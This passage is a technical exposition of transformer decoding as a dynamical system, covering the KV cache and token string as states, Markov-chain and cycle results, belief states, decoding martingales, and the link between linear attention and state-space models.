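# Transformer decoding as a dynamical system: hidden-state trajectories and the state-space view of attention

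## How a transformer generates text, and what counts as a dynamical system

Almost every current large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. Given a piece of text, a transformer returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To generate a longer text, a computer runs the network, picks one of the candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often thousands of times. Each output becomes part of the next input, much as a planet's position tonight is the starting point for its motion tomorrow. Because of this resemblance, many researchers describe language models with dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change under a repeated rule. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 of these papers. They borrow terms such as trajectory, attractor and chaos,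 which have exact meanings, and whether a transformer fits them depends on the details of how it computes.

### One decoding step

GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by present standards but shares its basic design with its successors. Pakniyat (2026) sets out its full computation in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. A learned table gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding. The model adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text, so the same word starts from different numbers at positions 3 and 300. The sum is the token's hidden vector at layer 0. Many papers call such a vector a "hidden state", although whether it is a state in the technical sense is open to dispute.

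Twelve blocks then revise the hidden vectors. Each block contains an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the current vector x, computes a correction F(x), and replaces x with x + F(x). The vector passed between blocks is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands this sum to show that the hidden vector after any block equals the embedding plus every correction so far, with twenty-four corrections by the end of GPT-2 small. Each part computes its correction from a normalised copy of x, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the direction of x matters more than its length.

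Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) explain in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* that attention is the only operation through which one token can affect another. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position t, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including t. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If "The", "cat" and "sat" receive weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then most of the correction at "sat" comes from the value of "cat". Each block of GPT-2 small runs twelve of these computations, called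 attention heads, in parallel, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. A further matrix merges their outputs into one correction. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

Attention gives zero weight to later tokens, so adding a token at the end leaves every earlier hidden vector unchanged, along with the keys and values computed from it. Software therefore stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer in the KV cache. Laus and colleagues divide generation into two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Decoding then passes only the newest token through the blocks, compares its query with the stored keys, and appends its own key and value. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 12 × 12 × 64 × 2 = 18,432 numbers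 to the cache, so a full context of 1,024 tokens takes almost 19 million.

After the last block, the model normalises the newest token's hidden vector and multiplies it by one more matrix. This gives 50,257 scores, the logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The model divides them by a number called the temperature and applies softmax to get probabilities. Suppose there were only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 they would have probabilities of 73% and 27%, at temperature 0.5 they would have 88% and 12%, and at temperature 2 they would have 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top candidate takes all the probability, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding. At any higher temperature the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the step starts over. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic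 Dynamics of Generative AI*, condense the loop into one line:

next token ~ softmax((W · f(context) + b) / τ)

Here f is the transformer up to its last hidden vector, W and b are the learned parameters that produce the logits, and τ is the temperature. Statisticians would call this a nonlinear autoregressive model, because it predicts the next value of a series from its past values.

### States, rules and trajectories

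A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state must contain enough information to determine, given the next input, what the system does next or the probabilities of what it might do. A pendulum's state must include both its angle and its velocity, because a pendulum that points straight down may be at rest or passing through at full speed. *It's about time* (John, Sawyer and colleagues, 2022), an introduction to these ideas for brain researchers, describes all possible states as a space in which the system occupies one point at any instant. A trajectory is the system's path through that space.

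The present state determines the next state in a deterministic system, but only the probability distribution over next states in a stochastic one. In both cases, a description of the system counts as a state only if it has the Markov property, meaning that once it is known, information about the past doesn't improve predictions of the future.

An autonomous system applies the same rule at every step, xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ), while a non-autonomous system uses a rule that changes from step to step, xₙ₊₁ = fₙ(xₙ). The outcome of a non-autonomous system therefore depends on its starting time as well as its starting state, as the appendix to *Evolving Network Model that Almost Regenerates Epileptic Data* (2016) explains. Outside input can also make the rule change. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) treats recurrent networks, an older design that carries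 a fixed-size vector from step to step, as non-autonomous because a stream of inputs drives them.

Under the rule x → 0.5x + 1, a state that starts at 10 moves to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and ever closer to 2. A state that starts at 2 stays there, so 2 is a fixed point. It is also an attractor, because nearby starting points approach it, and the set of all starting points that approach it is its basin. Attractors can also be cycles or more complicated sets. John and colleagues caution that whether something is an attractor depends on the equations a researcher assumes, so recordings alone cannot establish it. This caution applies to everything measured in real networks.

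The Jacobian measures how a small change in the current state changes the next one. For x → 0.5x + 1 it is 0.5, so each step halves the gap between two trajectories. For a state made of many numbers, it is a matrix with one entry for each pair of output and input. If the gap instead doubles at each step, two trajectories that start 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step and 1.024 apart after ten. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which the gap grows per step, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for doubling and −0.69 for halving. When the exponent is positive, long forecasts require very precise measurements of the starting state. If the gap doubles at each step, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

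Exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic, since the balances of two savings accounts earning compound interest also separate exponentially. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) adopts a definition in which a chaotic system is deterministic, stays within a bounded region and never settles into repetition, while nearby trajectories separate exponentially. The exponent in that definition is an idealisation that assumes infinitely small gaps followed over unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos* notes that exponents computed over a finite time do not agree with it. The difference is large for a transformer's layers, which number between 6 and about 100, and Farid accepts only finite-time exponents there.

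### Depth and position

Papers on transformers use two indices as time. Depth is the layer number within a single run of the network, and position is the token's number in the text. The grid below shows every hidden vector of a three-block model for a three-token text, where h(2,3) is the vector after block 2 at position 3.

| | Position 1: "The" | Position 2: "cat" | Position 3: "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
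| Layer 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) |
| Layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) |
| Layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) |
| Layer 0 (embedding) | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) |

A depth trajectory follows one column upward through the layers. For "cat" it consists of h(0,2), h(1,2), h(2,2) and h(3,2). *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses such paths to classify whether the reasoning in a statement is valid, and likens each residual update to one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. A position trajectory follows one row, for instance h(3,1), h(3,2), h(3,3). *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the top row. Its models generated up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding, and a second pass over the finished text recorded the final-layer vector at the last prompt token and at every token after it. Jaca and colleagues call depth trajectories "vertical" and position trajectories "horizontal".

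The network never computes a vector from others in the same row. It computes h(2,3), for example, from h(1,1), h(1,2) and h(1,3), which are all one layer down. Neighbours in a row do share much of their input. Vectors in the top row are even more separate, because no attention head takes its keys or values from the final layer's output. The vector h(3,2) can therefore affect h(3,3) only through the token that the model picks for position 3, and if a prompt has already supplied that token, h(3,2) has no effect on h(3,3).

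The axes also follow different rules. Every block has its own weights, so motion through depth is non-autonomous, and in GPT-2 small it ends after twelve steps. Generation reruns the same frozen network for each token, so Pakniyat models it as a random process under an unchanging rule. Greedy decoding makes this process deterministic. Farid counts training as a further kind of time, but the weights do not change during generation. Pakniyat complains that control theorists "routinely conflate" depth with generation. The complaint is fair, since a proof that hidden vectors cluster across layers gives no reason to expect the generated text to fall into a loop.

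### What a dynamical account would have to show

Such an account would be useful to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that existing work mostly examines static snapshots and seldom describes activity over the course of generation. *Priors in Time* (2025) addresses a similar gap with a method designed to capture temporal structure, and compares it with standard feature-finding tools on material including stories.

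*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* is an encouraging precedent because it used fixed points to make trained recurrent networks much easier to understand. Close to a fixed point, a complicated nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one. But recurrent networks are a convenient case, because the vector that researchers plot is the network's state by design and the same weights act on it at every step. Neither is guaranteed for a single hidden vector in a transformer, so researchers need evidence about what the state is, whether the rule that updates it stays fixed, and whether the dynamical description predicts anything that simpler accounts do not.

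Published definitions of the state differ greatly in size. *ControlJEPA* (2026) writes generation as hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), where hₜ is the final-layer vector at one position and xₜ₊₁ is the next token. In a model like GPT-2 small, that state would be 768 numbers. *Trace as State* (2026) includes the current position, the keys and values at every layer, and any other stored buffers, which can amount to millions of numbers. Together with the new token, these determine the next state. Jaca and colleagues define their system on a whole window of hidden vectors but follow only the newest one in their analysis. A single vector might carry enough information to stand in for the rest, but this would need to be tested.

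When neuroscientists record only some of a brain's neurons, the recorded trajectories can cross themselves. *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making* describes how these crossings leave the direction of flow ambiguous, because the dimensions that would have kept the trajectories apart are missing. In a deterministic autonomous system, the same complete state must always lead to the same future.

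Whether the rule stays fixed depends partly on that choice of state. The work on epileptic data notes that researchers who cannot observe all of a system's variables can still model the ones they observe, using a rule that varies over time. Similarly, a transformer can generate text by one unchanging rule for the full state, while the final-layer vectors in a plot appear to follow a different rule at every token because the plot omits the growing cache.

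Prediction is the hardest test of a dynamical description, because the vocabulary can fit a behaviour well without adding any knowledge. Farid distinguishes between describing a behaviour in dynamical terms, explaining it well enough to predict how it changes with a parameter, and using the explanation to fix a problem. For example, language models sometimes write the same phrase over and over, and calling this a periodic orbit does not help us understand it. The term becomes useful if it helps predict something like the temperature at which the model will stop repeating itself, and if the next-token probabilities would not have given the same answer just as easily. Similarly, the whole trajectory of hidden vectors is useful for predicting whether an answer is correct only if it does so better than a single vector.

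## Exact results: what the state of a decoding transformer is

Because a trained transformer's weights are frozen, some questions about its state can be settled by proof. Pakniyat proves that the KV cache and the newest token together form an exact state. The text itself is also an exact state, and a far smaller one. It is harder to determine whether a single hidden vector, which is what most trajectory plots show, is an exact state.

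### The cache is a state

Pakniyat first proves, by induction over the layers, that a new token leaves every earlier hidden vector unchanged. This is true at layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token and position. If it is true at one layer, it is true at the next, because normalisation and the MLP treat each position separately and attention gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero.

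Only the new token's own hidden vectors are left to compute. The number of entries in the cache gives the token's position, and the cache supplies the earlier keys and values that attention needs in each block. If Xₙ is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, then two fixed functions describe the whole step:

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

logits = η(Xₙ, w)

The function φ appends the new keys and values to the cache, and η gives the logits for the token after w. Neither uses any information about the past beyond the cache and the pending token, and neither changes from step to step. These two therefore meet the definition of a state, with an autonomous rule. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid et al., 2024) had already described the transformer similarly, as a recurrent network whose state can grow without limit.

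Pakniyat goes further and calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic", but the proof establishes only that it is sufficient. The cache isn't minimal, because anyone with the model can rebuild all of it from the tokens, which take less space. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with its cache and once recomputing everything from scratch, and the two outputs were identical in every case.

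This table compares the candidates for GPT-2 small with a full context of 1,024 tokens. The storage column assumes 16 bits per number, a common precision for running language models.

| Candidate state | Contents | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer hidden vector | 768 numbers | 12,288 bits |
| Token string | 1,024 tokens | about 16,000 bits |
| KV cache | 18,874,368 numbers | about 302 million bits |

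A token takes about 15.6 bits because there are 50,257 possible tokens. The cache is almost 19,000 times larger than the string but contains no extra information. It saves time, because a program that stored only the string would have to reprocess every earlier token at each step.

As a compromise, Qasim and colleagues propose storing one residual vector per token and recomputing the keys and values when needed. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, this takes 5 kilobytes per token instead of 136. They justify it with what they call a Markov property: the vectors of all tokens at any one layer determine the next-token probabilities. This is correct, but it concerns only the next token. To process the token after that, the lower blocks need keys and values from lower layers, and the forward computation can't recover these from vectors higher up. Only layer 0, which is the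 token string in another form, directly supplies everything needed for all later steps.

Discarding part of the cache loses information. Qasim and colleagues tried five methods that delete cache entries to save memory, and the resulting text matched the original at only 5% to 28% of tokens. Oren and colleagues, however, report results close to the full model's on four long-text tasks, in some cases with one-eighth of the cache. These findings are compatible because a model can give an equally good answer in different words, so a reduced cache may be good enough for a task without being a state that reproduces the same trajectory.

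### The string as a state, and the Markov chain it defines

Researchers used the token string as the state before they used the cache. In May 2023, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues) examined whether a user could steer a chatbot into any chosen state through prompts, as control theorists do for aircraft and power plants. The paper observes that the network is a stateless function that always gives the same response to the same context, and that it acquires memory only because the program feeds its output back in. The paper defines the state as the window of the most recent C tokens. At each step, the oldest token drops out, the rest move one place to the left, and a new one enters on the right.

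The autoregressive model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues has an order (the number of past values it uses) equal to the length of the context window, which can reach about a million. The usual way to simplify such a model is to treat the whole window as a single state. The next window then depends only on the present one, so the process is a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

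*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any model with a finite vocabulary and context window is a Markov chain whose states are the strings that fit in the window. Its example is a tiny GPT-like model with a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible strings, so the chain has 14 states. From 01, the model can move to 010 or 011. The string 010 fills the window, so the model deletes the oldest digit before adding a new one, and moves to 100 or 101. The researchers prompted the model with all 14 strings to get its complete table of transition probabilities.

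Once the window is full it stays full, so the chain never returns to shorter strings. Any full window can eventually lead to any other, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain therefore has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities that it approaches from any prompt. In their tiny model, the chain took about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but it had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

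This has a real consequence. If a model samples from its full softmax distribution and reads only a finite window, no prompt can influence its output forever. But the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the influence lasts. The bound on the remaining distance to the stationary distribution after n steps, with a window of K tokens, is

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. In GPT-2 small there are about 10^4814 full windows. The probabilities of reaching them must add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed 10^−4814, and the bound becomes meaningful only after more than 10^4814 tokens. In plotting the bound for three large language models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million, which is far higher than any such model allows. Actual models may forget their prompts much sooner, but nothing in the theorem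 says when. The transition table is equally out of reach. By the same researchers' count, GPT-3's would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries, and the model trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

### Greedy decoding must end in a cycle

Under greedy decoding with a consistent tie-breaking rule, each window has exactly one successor. Pakniyat uses this to prove that the text must eventually repeat forever. There are finitely many windows, so by the pigeonhole principle a long enough run must visit some window twice. After the second visit the model does exactly what it did after the first, so it keeps returning to that window. This also rules out chaos in the strict sense for this idealised system, since a chaotic trajectory never settles into repetition.

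Deterministic dynamics on a finite set of states do not explain why a model starts looping within a few hundred tokens, although Pakniyat concludes that the repetitive loops of greedy decoding are "a direct consequence" of them. The proof guarantees a repeat only within about 10^4814 steps, and a computer generating a trillion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^30 tokens. If each window's successor were chosen at random, the first repeat would typically come after about the square root of the number of windows, or 10^2407 steps. Pseudorandom number generators are also deterministic and have finitely many states, yet good ones run for longer than anyone could wait without repeating.

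Such a loop is not a cycle in the proof's sense while the window is still filling, because each string is longer than the one before and no state can recur. If GPT-2 small repeats the same sentence from its 200th token, it is in a new state on every pass, and its probabilities can change each time. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured such changes by giving eleven models up to 200 copies of the same sentence or phrase. The probability of continuing the repetition rose with the number of copies, and within a few repetitions it was often high enough to keep common sampling methods that discard improbable tokens in the loop. Under greedy decoding, a loop continues as long as its next token is more probable than any other, which depends on what the model has learned and not on the number of possible windows. Chen and Wang also prove that sampling from the full distribution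 leaves a chance of escape at every step.

### What happens when the window is full

Both the Markov chain and the cycle proof assume that the program deletes the oldest token and then recomputes everything from the remaining text. Many programs instead slide the cache, deleting the oldest keys and values and keeping the rest unchanged. This difference changes what counts as a state.

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat" and must drop the first word. If the program truncates the string, the model processes "cat sat" as though the text started there. Krishnamurthy and colleagues define their model this way and apply the context limit to the whole computation at every layer. If the program instead slides the cache, it deletes the keys and values of "The" but keeps those of "cat". In every block after the first, the model computed the entries for "cat" from a vector that already contained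 information from "The" through attention, so the deleted word can still affect the output.

With a sliding cache, two texts that share their last 1,024 tokens can have different caches and different next-token probabilities. The string in the window is then no longer a state, although the cache still is. A deleted token's influence is limited, because each block can carry information forward by at most 1,023 positions. In a model with 12 blocks and a window of 1,024 tokens, the next-token probabilities can therefore depend only on the newest token and the 12 × 1,023 = 12,276 tokens before it. A string of 12,277 tokens would be a state, and the system would still be a finite Markov chain, but with many more states.

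The simple cache update in Pakniyat's first proof also stops working after truncation, because it requires the earlier hidden vectors to stay unchanged. Deleting the first token changes what every later token could attend to, and in GPT-2 it also shifts each token to a new position, so the program must recompute the entire cache. The cache update φ therefore describes generation until the window fills, and the chain on truncated strings describes generation afterwards.

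A third possibility is to never delete anything. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyse a transformer that generates forever and can always attend to its whole past. They asked whether a model could enter a condition that permanently affects its behaviour. The Markov chain theorem rules this out for a truncated window, but it doesn't apply here because the state keeps growing.

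They begin with a model that has one attention layer, no MLP and no information about position. It can't distinguish two occurrences of the same token, so its state consists of the current token and the frequency of each token so far. After 1,000 tokens, one more token changes each frequency by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The frequencies are therefore almost constant over short stretches, during which the model behaves like an ordinary Markov chain with a stationary distribution π*(P), where P is the list of frequencies. Over longer stretches, the new tokens gradually pull P towards π*(P), which itself moves as P changes. In the limit the frequencies follow an equation with no randomness in it:

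dP/ds = π*(P) − P

Here s grows like the logarithm of the number of tokens, so s increases by one each time the text becomes about 2.7 times longer. The drift per token therefore keeps slowing. A change that takes 1,700 tokens starting from the 1,000th token would take 1.7 million starting from the millionth.

For models with many layers, token frequencies are not enough, because the cache entry for a token depends on the context in which the model wrote it. Blumer and colleagues instead use the distribution of all vectors in the cache, and derive an equation of the same form. They prove that each model has a temperature above which this distribution approaches a single limit, regardless of the prompt. Below that temperature, convergence can fail, and they give an example with three tokens and a single layer that never converges.

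No single temperature is high enough for all models, because multiplying a model's output weights by τ exactly cancels the effect of sampling at temperature τ. The proof for the one-layer model uses constants that Blumer and colleagues show to exist but don't calculate, so we can't tell from it whether a particular model's threshold is above or below the temperatures people use. Still, the theorem predicts how long-run behaviour changes with a parameter, which is part of what a dynamical description is supposed to do and which counting states could not have done.

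### Is one hidden vector enough?

The final-layer hidden vector at the newest position determines the next-token probabilities, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone. To be a state, it would also have to determine the probabilities of all later tokens. *ControlJEPA* assumes this when it writes the next hidden vector as a function of the current one and the next token. However, a transformer can also use its cache to compute the next hidden vector.

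Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, use a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, which are equally common. The first token is A or B, the second is always C, and the third repeats the first. They assign a vector of two numbers to each partial sentence:

| Text so far | Hidden vector | Prediction for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, 50% each |
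| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The model predicts optimally, with a 50% chance of getting the first token right and no errors afterwards. Yet A and B have the same vector, because C follows both. Given (−1, 1) and the next token C, an update rule would have to produce (1, −1) in one case and (1, 1) in the other, which no function can do. A transformer can distinguish the two cases because its last position can attend to the first token. The cache holds that token's identity at a lower layer, so the final vector at the first position doesn't need to repeat it.

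Hu and colleagues call a vector a belief state if some procedure, random or not, can use it to generate the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. They prove in Theorem 3 that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the vector entering the output layer is a belief state. The proof uses the two-sentence language as a counterexample. The theorem doesn't establish how often real models lack a belief state.

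Predicting several future tokens separately doesn't help. Hu and colleagues consider the four sentences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which D means that the next two tokens are the same and S means that they differ. After either letter, each of the next two tokens is A half the time and B half the time. A model can therefore get every separate prediction right while giving D and S the same vector, which doesn't distinguish the pairs that can follow D from those that can follow S. To fix this, the researchers propose a different training objective.

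Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that different prompts almost surely have different final vectors at their last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a transformer are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. The function isn't zero everywhere, because for any two different prompts the researchers can construct weights that give them different vectors. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one. The researchers also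 prove that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

In experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. They counted vectors as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They add that someone could deliberately make two prompts share a vector, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and that quantisation, the rounding of numbers to save memory, might also cause this.

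The two theorems don't contradict each other. Hu and colleagues chose an encoder that gives A and B exactly the same vector, and by the second theorem a transformer with random initial weights has no chance of ending up with such an encoder. It could end up very close, with (−1, 1) for A and (−1, 1.000001) for B. Because these vectors differ, someone could in principle identify the prompt from its vector, run the transformer on it and generate the rest of the sentence. The vector therefore meets the literal definition of a belief state. For the same reason, the equation in *ControlJEPA* is true for some function F, which recovers the prompt, adds the next token and runs the whole model again.

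Such an F is useless as a description of the dynamics. After the next token, C, it would have to turn a difference of 0.000001 into a difference of 2, so even a tiny measurement or rounding error would ruin its prediction. A vector can contain the information without a simple update rule being able to use it. The final-layer vector at a position is also used only to predict the next token, so training on that task alone does little to keep A and B far apart.

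Recovering the prompt is difficult too. Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm that works through the text from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. For a 1,024-token GPT-2 prompt, it would need at most 1,024 × 50,257, or about 51 million, trials. But it requires the hidden vectors at all positions, and the researchers leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

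Finite precision also limits the theorem, which treats the entries of a vector as real numbers with unlimited digits. At 16 bits per number, GPT-2 small's hidden vector can take at most 2^12,288 values, but there are about 2^15,992 strings of 1,024 tokens, so some strings must share a vector whatever the weights are. At 32 bits per number, there would be enough values for each string to have its own. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, so the vectors of sensible texts could still all be different, as they were in the experiments.

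A claim that the hidden vector is a state therefore needs both a proof that prompts remain distinct and a test of how well a rule of limited complexity, such as a linear map or a small network, can predict later decoding steps from that vector. The result should be compared with the same prediction made from the cache or the recent text.

### Where the randomness comes from

In the idealised transformer, the same string always produces the same hidden vectors and logits, and randomness enters only when the program draws a token. The program usually draws tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, so someone who knew the string and the generator's internal state could predict the entire text. Real hardware deviates slightly from this ideal. Qasim and colleagues note that their recomputed keys and values match the stored ones exactly only when the operations are performed in the same order,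 because rounding errors can differ otherwise.

Soatto and colleagues represent sampling as a noise term added to the newest entry of the window. This noise is very different from the small jitter in a physical measurement, because a single draw can replace "yes" with "no", and all later text depends on the word drawn.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, study how these random draws add up. They define the prediction error at each step as a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other, minus the model's probabilities. With two candidates at 73% and 27%, the error is (0.27, −0.27) if the model draws the first and (−0.73, 0.73) if it draws the second. The first entry averages 0.73 × 0.27 − 0.27 × 0.73 = 0. The running total of these errors is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings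 in a fair game.

The difference is zero on average because the program draws the token from the model's probabilities, which makes the second list the expected value of the first. This proof doesn't depend on attention, layers or training, so it also holds for a transformer with random weights, a table of word pairs or a loaded die with known odds. The word "error" is misleading here, because the expected error is zero even when the model writes nonsense.

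Zhu and colleagues also calculate how far the total typically strays from zero. The expected squared length of the total error vector equals the expected sum of 1 − p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token it drew. In the example with 73% and 27%, one step contributes 1 − (0.73² + 0.27²), or about 0.39. The sum requires only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services report without the full distribution. The formula also follows from the way the program draws tokens, so close agreement with measurements shows that the software samples correctly. Over repeated runs, Zhu and colleagues measured a squared length of 796 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where the formula gave 782, and 210 for a Qwen model with 72 billion, where it gave 214.

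Their test of the zero average is weaker still. They followed the running total in a single text and found that its average over 300 randomly chosen vocabulary entries stayed near zero. But the entries of each error always add up to zero, because the 1 for the chosen token cancels the probabilities, which sum to one. Greedy decoding would therefore pass the same test, although it breaks the martingale. If a model always took the first candidate in the example, the total after 100 steps would be (27, −27), which is far from zero but averages to zero across the two entries.

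The size of the fluctuations does differ between models. The formula gives 865 for the smallest Llama model and 462 for the largest, and 623 and 214 for the corresponding Qwen models. Larger models tended to give higher probabilities to the tokens they drew. But standard measures of uncertainty already capture this. Over 300 texts, the fluctuation per token correlated at 0.99 with the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Without dividing by length, the correlation was 0.72, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of extra information about the whole trajectory. A simpler explanation is that the undivided sum grows with every token, so it partly measures the text's length.

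## Exact results: attention rewritten as a recurrence, and its relation to state-space models

A standard attention layer needs a growing cache because it compares each new query with every earlier key. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a layer without the softmax function can replace this cache with a single fixed-size matrix. Such a layer is a recurrent network, and it computes exactly the same function as certain state-space models, a family of designs that developed separately from the transformer. The equivalence does not extend to softmax attention, which GPT-2 and most of its successors use.

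### Linear attention

Suppose a layer uses the dot product of a query and a key directly as the weight. The output at position t is then

yₜ = (k₁ · qₜ) v₁ + (k₂ · qₜ) v₂ + … + (kₜ · qₜ) vₜ

Each term (k · q) v equals (v kᵀ) q, where v kᵀ is the matrix that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. All the terms share one query, so the layer can add up the matrices first and multiply the total by the query once:

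Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The table works through three tokens both ways. A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

| Token | Key | Value | Query | Weighted sum of values | Matrix S | S times query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1·(2, 1) = (2, 1) | [2 0; 1 0] | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 1·(2, 1) + 2·(0, 3) = (2, 7) | [2 0; 1 3] | (2, 7) |
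| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2·(2, 1) + 1·(0, 3) + 3·(1, 0) = (7, 5) | [3 1; 1 3] | (7, 5) |

The weighted sum requires all the earlier keys and values, whereas the recurrence requires only the four numbers in S. Katharopoulos and colleagues also divide each output by the sum of its weights, which equals the dot product of the query with a running total of the keys. After three tokens that total is (2, 2), and its dot product with the last query is 6, which matches 2 + 1 + 3. Because dot products can be negative, they first pass queries and keys through a function φ that makes every entry positive. Their linear transformers performed about as well as ordinary ones on image generation and speech recognition, and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

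An attention head in GPT-2 small has keys and values of 64 numbers each. With linear attention, it would keep a matrix of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, while softmax attention adds 128 numbers to the cache for each token. The cache and the matrix are the same size at 32 tokens, and at the full context of 1,024 tokens the cache is 32 times larger.

The matrices of all the heads and layers together form a state of fixed size, which researchers have looked for without success in a single hidden vector. Within one layer, if two copies of S differ and then receive the same keys and values, the difference between them stays constant. The Jacobian of the state update is therefore the identity matrix, and the Lyapunov exponent is zero.

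Old entries in S don't decay, but they can interfere with one another. In the example, the query (1, 0) matches the first key exactly and returns the first value, (2, 1), after one token. After three tokens it returns (3, 1), because the third key overlaps with the first, so the third value also contributes to the result. Orthogonal keys don't interfere, but a 64-dimensional space has at most 64 mutually orthogonal directions.

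### State-space models and masked attention

A state-space model carries a vector h from one token to the next. In the selective version, which the Mamba architecture introduced, the rule for a single input number xₜ is

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the old state is kept, the vector Bₜ how the input changes the state, and the vector Cₜ how the layer computes its output from the state. A "selective" model computes all three from the current token, so it can retain some inputs and ignore others. S4, an earlier design, uses the same A, B and C at every step.

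Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, connect this rule to attention by writing out what the state contains. Starting from zero, the state after three tokens is

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight of input i in output t is

Mₜᵢ = Cₜᵀ (Aₜ … Aᵢ₊₁) Bᵢ

These weights fill a triangular matrix, just as causal attention weights do. Now suppose that Aₜ multiplies every entry of the state by the same number aₜ, between 0 and 1. The weight becomes (aₜ … aᵢ₊₁) × (Cₜ · Bᵢ), so C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, while the product of the a's discounts older tokens. With every a equal to 1, this is linear attention. With every a equal to 0.5, the discounts for three tokens are

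| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

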